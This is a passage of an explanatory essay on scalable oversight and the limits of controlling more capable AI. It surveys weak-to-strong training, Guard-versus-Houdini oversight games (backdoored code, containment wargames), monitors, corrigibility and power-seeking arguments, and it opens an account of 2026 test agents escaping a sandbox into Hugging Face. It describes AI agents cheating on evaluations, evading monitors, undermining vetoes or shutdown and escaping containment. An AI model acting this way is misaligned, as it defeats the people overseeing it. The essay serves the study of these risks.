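The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling.

The teacher's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but the student can learn its systematic ones. If the teacher always accepts confident-sounding falsehoods, a student that accepts them too will match the labels better than one that rejects them. Human overseers are likely to make systematic mistakes like this on the questions they understand least.

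In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which of two chatbot answers is better, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented this in April as a way to use language models to scale up scalable oversight.

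However, the agents had help that a real overseer would lack. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see each score. Nobody has correct labels to score against when a question is beyond every human. The agents also exploited flaws in the data and the scoring that the researchers had not foreseen. Wen and colleagues transferred two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, and one failed on code. They then tried another of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by half a point, which was within the noise, though they suspect they implemented the method badly.

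### Chains of overseers

Debate and weak labels both rely on one overseer to supervise a system across the whole capability gap. A chain of overseers divides the gap into smaller ones. People check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system helps to check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan of this kind, in which each generation of AI agents supplies the evidence that the next is not pursuing a hidden objective. The hope is that if each step is small, the current system will be able to do the research needed to make the next one safe.

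Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They model oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker system, and a Houdini that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the difference determines the Guard's chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_H is the Houdini's rating and E_G is the Guard's. A Guard wins 50% of games when the ratings are equal and 9.1% when it is 400 points behind. Each model gets separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game, because skill at catching and skill at evading may grow at different rates.

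Engels and colleagues then asked how these ratings depend on general ability. As a measure of general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. They proposed a curve with three phases:

- Below a certain general ability, g₁, a model cannot really play the game, and its rating in the game stays flat at E₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, its rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁), so each extra point of general ability g adds α points.
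- Above g₂, the rating is flat again because the model already plays as well as the game allows. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

All three phases appeared in a simple counting game in which the models wrote programs that competed against each other. The best case for oversight is that the Houdini reaches its upper plateau early, because after that a more intelligent Houdini is no harder to catch. Machine-checked proof comes close to this case.

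### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games, each a simplified version of a real oversight problem. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system at the end of the chain is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
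|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the true answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find one hidden opponent in a group of six by talking and voting | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini has deliberately hidden in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a text simulation of an AI company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% |

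*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 with the same four figures.

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other three games, but a Debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the others. The estimated success rates are therefore poor for all four games, and they get worse as the gap widens. A plain-language summary by the same researchers, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts the chance of success near zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it levels off at about 50%.

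Who wins a game depends on where each side starts as well as how much it improves with general ability. In Wargames, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis hardly did, yet oversight had the lowest estimated success rate of the four games because the Guards started so far behind. In Backdoor Code, the Guards started ahead, but the Houdinis gained on them. Abler Houdinis were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, though their working faults were no harder to spot than a weaker model's. Engels and colleagues conclude that builders should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and also improves more with general ability than the system it checks.

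These numbers are weak evidence about real AI systems. The Houdinis were ordinary chatbots following instructions to play a part, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The games were simple, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. Chatbot Arena votes measure which answers people like, which is only roughly the same as intelligence. The models are also out of date. Their ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so the success rates at a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data and assuming that neither side reaches a plateau. The estimates are too pessimistic if Houdinis do reach one, and too optimistic if Guards reach one first.

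### When more steps help

The mathematics of the chain is useful even if the measured ratings are wrong, because it indicates what a chain would need in order to work. In the simplest case, a player's rating in the game rises by one point for every point of general ability, for Guards and Houdinis alike. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400)]^(−n)

The general gap, A, is how far the final system is ahead of the first overseer in general ability. The domain gap, D, is the final system's rating as Houdini minus the first overseer's rating as Guard.

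For a general gap of 400 points, suppose first that the domain gap is 0. The final system is more intelligent overall but no better at evading than the first overseer is at catching, so a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer first faces an intermediate system 200 points above it in general ability, whose Houdini rating is 200 points below the overseer's Guard rating. The overseer wins 76.0% of the time. The second step has the same odds, so both succeed 57.7% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82.3% of the time, but the chance that all three succeed falls to 55.7%.

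Now suppose the domain gap is also 400 points. Oversight in a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps lowers the success rate to 5.8%. Each overseer then faces an opponent 200 points better at the game and wins 24.0% of the time, and both overseers must win.

A chain therefore helps when overseers have the advantage against opponents of equal general ability, and otherwise hurts. Even in games that overwhelmingly favour the overseer, the best number of steps is only about 2.3 for every 400 points of difference in general ability, because each extra step is another chance to fail. The better of the two examples still fails more than 40% of the time.

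It is hard to know which example is closer to real oversight. The domain gap may be large in the reviews that matter most for safety, because faults are easier to hide than to rule out. But developers can record, rerun and restrict a system, and the Guards had few of these advantages in the experiments by Engels and colleagues.

### The control half-life

Oversight also has to succeed repeatedly. Suppose that each round of it has a probability q of failing, that any failure means a permanent loss of control, and that rounds come at intervals of τ. Engels and colleagues give the chance of still being in control at time t as

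P(t) = (1 − q)^(t/τ)

The control half-life is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − q)

If each round has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of still having control falls to 50% after about 6.6 rounds, or about 13 months for a company that trains a new model every two months. With a 1% chance of failure, it takes 69 rounds, or more than eleven years at the same pace. Halving the number of rounds per year doubles these times even if oversight doesn't improve, which gives defenders of pacing a simple argument.

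But the formula assumes that every round carries the same, independent risk. This overstates the danger if overseers learn from near misses or if most failures are recoverable. The formula is also wrong if the uncertainty is mostly about whether the method works at all. If there is a 10% chance that a method is unsound and a 90% chance that it always works, the chance of keeping control is 90% after one round and still 90% after fifty. The formula could also understate the danger, since q may rise from round to round if systems improve faster than oversight does.

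### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes something close to one step of a real chain. In most of the work, a strong model corrected weaker ones, which is easier than the reverse. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to remove ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), from small open models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's score on several public tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

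For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

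They then tested the reverse, having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples.

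This is the most encouraging result so far for the idea of a chain, but the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. The faults were also known in advance, and an audit that could detect them already existed. Sonnet 5 only had to raise a score, which is much easier than working out what might be wrong with a stronger system. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as one way such a programme could fail. They also expect correction to slow as systems improve, because some faults may appear only during days of continuous work, and each experiment would then take days too. General ability is easier to measure, so it could keep improving as fast as before.

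### Signals that overseers miss

Weakness is not the only reason why an overseer can fail. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied AI monitors that check whether an assistant serving several customers has given one of them another's private data. A monitor reads a short exchange in which a customer asks for, say, the delivery address on file and the assistant supplies one. If the leaked address looks just as plausible as the right one, even a superintelligent monitor can only guess, because nothing in the exchange distinguishes the two cases. The best accuracy that any monitor can reach from a single exchange is

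½ + ½ TV

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when leaks and correct answers look exactly alike and 1 when they never do. Xu defines the oversight gap as the difference between this maximum and what a monitor achieves. (Chan and colleagues' oversight gap is a different quantity.)

In the easiest version of the test, the assistant gave a blood type when asked for an address. A 20-line program caught every such leak. Nine language models averaged 60.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and the best reached 70%. Adding one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

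To do much better, the models needed something to compare the answer with. In a harder version with no clue in the exchange, six models scored 100% when they had the customer's true details and a rule for comparing them with the answer. With the details but no rule, they averaged 68.2%. They scored 90.0% when they could compare the answer with one from a second run of the request, in which other customers' data had been changed. When they had to imagine the second run instead of seeing it, they did no better than chance.

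Xu found no link between a model's general capability and the size of its gap. The correlation was 0.15, but a study of nine models could have detected only a strong one. The most capable models tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the current leaders. It would therefore be rash to assume that a monitor from late 2026 would overlook the blood type.

Even so, the study weakens a common argument for the limits view, that oversight fails because the overseer is less intelligent than the system. Some of the failures had simple remedies, such as a better instruction or a second run, and a weak overseer with the right evidence beat a stronger one without it. But someone has to anticipate what to compare. A narrow check caught 99.7% of leaks in the part of the answer where Xu expected them, but only 1.4% of those elsewhere. A broad check caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere,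 but it also flagged 75.7% of harmless exchanges. Success on one problem also did not guarantee success on another. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties when it used a second run and a rule to find leaks, but only 50% when it used the same procedure to detect sycophancy. And a system that recognised the second run as a test could behave well just for that run.

### Overseers that only raise objections

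Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, ask less of the weak overseers. They don't have to know the best action, as long as their scores change when an action departs from a safe default, such as doing nothing. A strong agent rates the usefulness U(a) of each possible action a. Several overseers also score each action, and the differences between their scores for the action and for the default add up to a penalty Δ(a). The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

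U(a) − λΔ(a)

The larger λ is, the more often the agent falls back on the default. After each action, λ changes according to how things went:

λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm that the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that if the default is safe enough, the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α, even when an adversary arranges the circumstances. In a test on software tasks, weaker overseers kept the rate of harm from a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the chosen rate.

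Two conditions limit the guarantee's value for the most capable systems. First, someone must be able to tell after each action whether it did harm, and people cannot do this on the hardest tasks. Second, the guarantee covers only the average harm over many actions. That suits a coding agent whose mistakes are small and reversible, but low average harm is little help to a company if a single action can destroy it.

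### Whether AI overseers share the errors of the systems they check

Most of these methods rely on AI to check AI, which works badly if the checker has the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI systems than for human researchers, because models often share weights, training data and training methods. Safeguards that look independent may then fail together when a new system learns to do something that their designers had all ruled out.

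There is already some evidence that AI models share errors. Two leading models reviewed an early version of Xu's test and certified that none of its 40 scenarios gave away the answer. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting the fault overturned three of Xu's own findings.

Chen and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before each run and afterwards confirmed which agents had cheated. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, and none of those attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. The 2.4% would exclude any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 tends to overlook. The operating system kept the final test data out of the agents' reach, so the experiment did not rely on the model alone. Chen and colleagues add that their agents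 were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

Debate is vulnerable to the same problem. If both debaters believe the same falsehood, neither will point it out, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. A shared error can also pass up a chain of systems. If one system wrongly clears its successor, a system that nobody should have trusted inspects the next one, and the people at the bottom of the chain may see only favourable reports.

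Builders can reduce the overlap between checkers' blind spots by using models from different developers, and by giving as much of the checking as possible to ordinary programs, which don't share a language model's blind spots. To measure the overlap, Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The errors nobody finds would show how much the blind spots overlap, at least for the kinds of error people think of planting.

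### What developers already use

Simple forms of AI oversight, such as Anthropic's automatic code review, are in everyday use. Constitutional AI, a method the company published in 2022, trains models partly on AI feedback guided by written principles. The checker doesn't have to be weaker than the system it checks in either case, so the success of these methods is not evidence that oversight works across a wide capability gap.

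None of the studies of debate, weak-to-strong training or nested chains reports a released model whose safety depends on the method, though companies may use more than they publish. The two cases closest to production were both at Anthropic. One was the trial on Sonnet 4, which produced a half-point gain. In the other, Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Opus 4.8, but customers received a version that had gone through Anthropic's own alignment training instead.

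## The argument that a wide gap defeats oversight

Nobody has yet shown that oversight works across a wide capability gap. Supporters of the oversight view can answer that the research is young. The strongest argument for limits is that more research will not be enough, because no method of oversight works once the gap is wide enough. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will come to exceed their overseers by a very wide margin.
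2. Some of these systems will have aims that conflict with those of their overseers.
3. An overseer cannot reliably detect or stop a far more capable opponent.
4. The first serious failure may be impossible to undo.

Critics usually reject only one or two of these, and they disagree about which. Some versions of the conclusion are also stronger than others. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims flatly that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control more intelligent agents". Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about AI, makes a weaker claim. He says in a 2022 passage quoted in *The Control Problem* that success is possible in principle but that people will fail on the "first critical try".

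### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that people could not control a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The essay sets five requirements for meaningful human control: comprehensibility, the ability to change the system's goals, boundaries on its behaviour, the power to override its decisions, and emergency shutdown. If an AI ran a hospital's drug supply, for example, the pharmacists would have to be able to find out why it had ordered ten thousand doses of one drug, make it give more weight to preventing shortages and less to cost, forbid it to use unlicensed suppliers, cancel a single order, and turn it off at once. Turning it off is of little use if the wards then run out of drugs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable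 way to continue essential services without it.

Comprehensibility is the most disputable requirement. In the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks how anyone could control something they can neither understand nor predict. But a bank can freeze an account without understanding how its owner is committing fraud. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension, instruction and control as three separate human capabilities. Control, in their sense, includes regaining command, for instance by unplugging the system, when people can neither understand it nor instruct it in the normal way. RISE, a Swedish research institute, similarly holds that control takes "signals good enough to act on", not access to every detail. In an experiment it describes, AI agents spent two weeks building software and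 got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step could begin. Aguirre could drop comprehensibility and keep the other four requirements, but he would then have to show that the signals stop being good enough. This is most likely if the system has a reason to falsify them.

Aguirre gives three arguments that a superintelligence would not meet his requirements. One is that control would pit people against an opponent faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would eventually lose whatever constraints they first placed on it.

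Another argument applies even if the system's aims are perfectly aligned with people's. Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. In a calendar year she experiences about a week. The staff mean well, but waiting for her would hold up everything, so they find ways to work around her. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes similar speeds in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the physical world and other software may slow it down. Such delays limit the analogy, which is strongest for work done entirely in software. A construction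 company, for example, cannot make concrete set fifty times faster, and its chief executive needs to approve a bridge only once.

Aguirre's remaining argument is that companies and countries are racing, delegation saves money, and systems might spread on their own. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that companies run by AI could operate much faster than companies run by people and would be easier to manage. These pressures make control less likely but not impossible. Aguirre allows that developers might be able to build a controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems, which have mathematical proofs of how they behave, if they extended its abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His claim is therefore partly a prediction about what companies will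 do, and laws can change what they do.

Clark finds the case harder to rebut than before because several problems that people like Aguirre predicted, such as reward hacking, have appeared in real systems. Their appearance is good evidence that training produces aims nobody wanted, but weaker evidence that nobody could stop such a system, since people noticed the problems.

### How far ahead AI systems will get

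Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap, and so could an economic feedback loop that Bales describes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, in which profits pay for research that brings more profits. Diminishing returns could weaken both loops. Aguirre expects AI to advance from human level to superintelligence much faster than most people assume, but the published measurements cannot settle this. They show rapid progress on tasks that are easy to verify and poor results on tasks that call for judgement.

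A system does not have to be better than people at everything to get past them. One that is mediocre at philosophy but superhuman at finding weaknesses in software may defeat an overseer who relies on software safeguards. Superhuman ability in pure mathematics, however, may give a system no advantage over its overseers. The premise is therefore most plausible for particular skills, such as hacking and concealment, and should be judged skill by skill.

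### Where conflicting aims would come from

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that an AI's aims would conflict with ours in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that engineers don't write an AI's goals but adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might end up with a goal that merely went along with being helpful in training. It could understand what its makers intended without sharing that aim, just as people who understand evolution do not feel obliged to have more children. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost any such goal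 is easier to reach with more resources and no human interference. They conclude that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, even if it did not hate people.

The analogy is weaker than they suggest, because evolution has no foresight, whereas developers can inspect a model, notice a bad tendency and change the training. But this helps only with tendencies that developers can detect, so the reply depends on oversight working.

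An AI with slightly wrong goals would also not necessarily try to seize power. Bales breaks the usual argument that it would into two claims, that some systems will choose actions because they promote a goal and that power is useful for many different goals. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that an AI would rationally try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of success. Suppose that an AI values continuing its job at 20, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If it has a 10% chance of success, an attempt is worth 10, so it stays at work. If it has the same aims but a 50% chance, an attempt is worth 50, so it tries. A wider capability gap can therefore make a harmless difference in aims dangerous by raising the chance of success, and the good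 conduct of a weak model is little evidence of what a stronger model with the same aims would do.

*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* disputes that the result would be conquest, arguing from evolutionary biology and game theory that mutually powerful agents often settle into other arrangements. But if the gap is very wide, humans and AI are no longer mutually powerful, and people would have less to bargain with.

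### Systems that accept correction

Overseers do not need to outmatch a system that shares their aims. Babies get what they need from their far more capable parents because the parents want them to thrive. The hope is to build AI with similar motives, or at least AI that lets people correct it and switch it off, a property researchers call corrigibility.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why an AI might want to keep its off switch. Their AI is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait for the person to allow or forbid the action. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth

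E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is never worse than either, because the AI learns something about U from the person's decision.

Real people make mistakes, and a simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p, where p is above one half, and −10 otherwise. Suppose also that the person decides wrongly with probability e in either case. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so waiting is better only if

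e < 1 − p

The AI gains from deferring to a person only if the person is wrong less often than the AI would be. An AI that is 60% sure of its action should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. If it is 95% sure, and that confidence is accurate, the person has to err less than 5% of the time. A widening capability gap can therefore remove this reason to defer, even if the AI wants exactly what its overseers want.

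*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an agent regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from an override, then a human veto is only a threat to the goal. A properly specified goal of human welfare would stop the agent from harming people, but would still give it a reason to make a veto less likely. It could do this without hurting anyone, until the veto was still formally in place but had no effect. The argument does not apply to agents that treat an override as evidence of their own mistakes, the attitude that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want to build in.

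Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an exact definition of a system that people can safely switch off. They call the property shutdown instructability. One condition is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system shuts down. The "do" means that the condition covers what would happen if someone requested shutdown, even if nobody ever does. The definition also requires that the human be vigilant, requesting shutdown whenever it is needed, and that shutting down do no harm on balance. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting their definition shuts down when it should, preserves the user's autonomy and avoids harming the user.

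The capability gap mainly threatens vigilance. Even if a system were perfectly obedient, its overseer might never press the shutdown button, because she would rely on the system for the information she needs to recognize when to press it. *Human Control* also points out that an agent can avoid shutdown even when the human is vigilant, by making itself so indispensable that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. The user then no longer has much choice about keeping it.

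### What computability theory rules out

Some writers claim there is a mathematical proof that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. They usually cite *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021), which defines containment as stopping a program when it would harm people and letting it run otherwise.

Their proof starts by assuming a perfect test for harm, which always determines correctly whether a program will do harm on a given input. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program does harm if and only if T finishes, so the test would also reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. The perfect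 test for harm therefore cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. It rules out a test that works on all programs, but many particular programs are easy to judge. One of the paper's examples, the busy beaver, now illustrates this. A busy beaver is a very simple program that makes as many marks as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify one. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that the leading candidate with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody knew whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

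An overseer can also do without a perfect test by approving only the programs she can prove safe. She would reject many harmless programs, but the theorem allows this. The proof doesn't depend on the capability gap, because it holds for simple programs as well as sophisticated ones, and even a superintelligent overseer could not build a perfect test.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as input. This is a serious practical difficulty, but their theorem does not prove it insurmountable. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no test can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They show that developers could instead build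 provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations, and they propose requiring every system to stop after a finite time. Someone would still have to define harm mathematically. Today's leading models are not built this way, and the undecidability result does rule out a universal test that could certify any finished model.

### Requisite variety

The other theoretical result comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety says that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. In its simplest form, if there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, then

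number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

If a regulator has only three responses to twelve kinds of disturbance, at least four different outcomes remain however well it chooses, so it cannot guarantee the one it wants. People who apply the law to AI argue that a superintelligence could do far more things than its overseers could respond to, so the overseers would lose control.

However, this simple form assumes that a response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, and many safeguards do. An AI agent may have a million ways of trying to get a payment approved, but a rule that blocks any payment above $500 without a manager's signature treats them all alike. A regulator needs separate responses only for disturbances that affect its goal and cannot be handled the same way. A lift's emergency brake, for example, works the same way whatever broke the cable. The payment rule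 fails if the agent can find a way around it, such as forging the signature or making a thousand payments of $499. The dispute is then about whether people can find and close such routes first, which Ashby's law cannot settle.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the law more useful by including time. A heating system that measures the temperature once a year will fail however powerful its boiler is. They also distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (effective variety), and only effective variety counts. If a company could shut down its AI agents in seconds but would never do so during a product launch, it lacks that response until the launch is over.

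### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability is not power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They would use familiar tools such as minimal permissions, audits and automatic cut-offs to limit what AI systems can reach, rather than how intelligent they are. They also doubt that AI will pull far ahead of people in some of the skills a takeover would require. For example, they predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

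Some evidence on persuasion counts against them. Chin and colleagues cite controlled debates on political and social questions in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic demographic details about the other person. But people risk little by changing their minds in a debate, so this does not show that an AI could persuade a guard to unlock the door.

Bales adds that AI gaining power and humans losing it are separate events. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical kinds would require AI to have extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

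Supporters of limits reply that capability is a way of getting power, since a system that is good at finding security holes can obtain permissions nobody gave it. Companies also give AI systems power voluntarily, because an agent that can act on its own is worth more than one that has to ask permission. The restrictions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend therefore have to hold against systems that become more useful, and perhaps better at bypassing security, every year.

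### Experts who know more than their employers

People already direct experts whose work they could not do. An article discussed by readers of the newsletter Understanding AI argues that AI systems will make more tactical decisions while people, such as generals, keep the strategic ones. It adds that people often give better feedback once they see a concrete proposal. For example, a chief executive might look at the blueprint of a new factory and notice that she forgot to ask for something. One reader objects that this assumes a limit on AI's intelligence, since an AI might eventually give better feedback than she does. That is true, but the AI would not necessarily take the decision from her, because she may still be the only authority on what she wants.

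A better reply is that employers, like the surgeon's patient and the company directors, rely on the expert's equals to do much of the checking. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes this point about authority in general. Exceptional human leaders had limited advantages and remained part of a society that could enforce its rules on them, while a superintelligence's advantage might put it beyond such enforcement. Even the limits on human leaders were fragile. Offices with emergency powers, such as the Roman dictatorship, tended to expand when the conditions that kept them stable weakened. A superintelligence might gain power without seizing it, by gradually displacing human decision-makers as people saw it outperform them on more and more problems.

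The comparison with experts therefore supports the oversight view only if AI overseers can take the place of those equals, despite any blind spots they share with the systems they check.

### A first failure that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky and Soares stress the difference between an AI that cannot yet overpower people and one that can. Developers can test the first kind as often as they like, but their methods have to work on the second, where a mistake could be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has left. AI is a harder case because a system that expects to lose a conflict has a reason to behave well until it expects to win.

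A natural objection is that companies will see small failures first and can learn from them, as airlines learned from crashes. Developers will also release many models with different abilities, and some may act against their overseers too early and fail in public. This makes a catastrophe without warning less likely, but developers may still learn the wrong lesson, and a remedy for a clumsy attempt may not work against a skilful one.

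Irreversibility also changes which kind of supervision is useful. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which operates before or during an action, from oversight, which can also take place afterwards. Investigating an accident can prevent the next one, but only if people survive to investigate.

The four premises together are less certain than any one of them. If someone gives the first premise an 80% chance of being true, and each later premise the same chance if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that a person can doubt every premise and still be left with a substantial risk, and that confidence in the conclusion requires very strong evidence for each premise.

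### Losing control to weaker systems

People can lose control of AI even without a wide capability gap, which the argument treats as the main danger. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them when success is not guaranteed. This definition focuses on people rather than the AI, so a government that wants to pay benefits fairly has control if it can do that, whatever its software is like.

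They say control requires four things. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need a wide enough variety of responses to handle disturbances, and the parts of their organisation must pursue compatible goals. AI can damage any of these while far below superintelligence. In the Netherlands, for example, AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. Courts could lose control of their caseload if people flooded them with AI-made fake evidence, even though the AI would not have gained control of anything.

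By this definition, people lose control all the time, and Chin and colleagues count missing a train as an example. Their finding that AI can already cause loss of control is therefore much less dramatic than it sounds. The Dutch authorities could still switch their system off, but people might be unable to do that with the superintelligence Aguirre describes. Chin and colleagues care most about whether people can recover from a failure. They recommend building institutions that can absorb a failure at one level and then reset and rebuild.

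If they are right, limiting AI capability would not be enough to keep people in control, because a modest system in a badly run institution can do serious harm. But their remedies mostly involve strengthening human institutions, and they acknowledge that the usual debate is about AI that could completely undermine human oversight, in which case no amount of control over those institutions would be enough.

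## What the incidents of 2026 show about control

The argument that a wide capability gap defeats oversight is about AI systems far more capable than people. The systems that escaped their overseers' control in 2026 were very good at finding weaknesses in software but mediocre at much else. In the most serious case, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

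### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model could do if misused and what safeguards it needs before release. The company therefore ran the test without many of the safeguards that protect its public products, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main remaining barrier was the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access.

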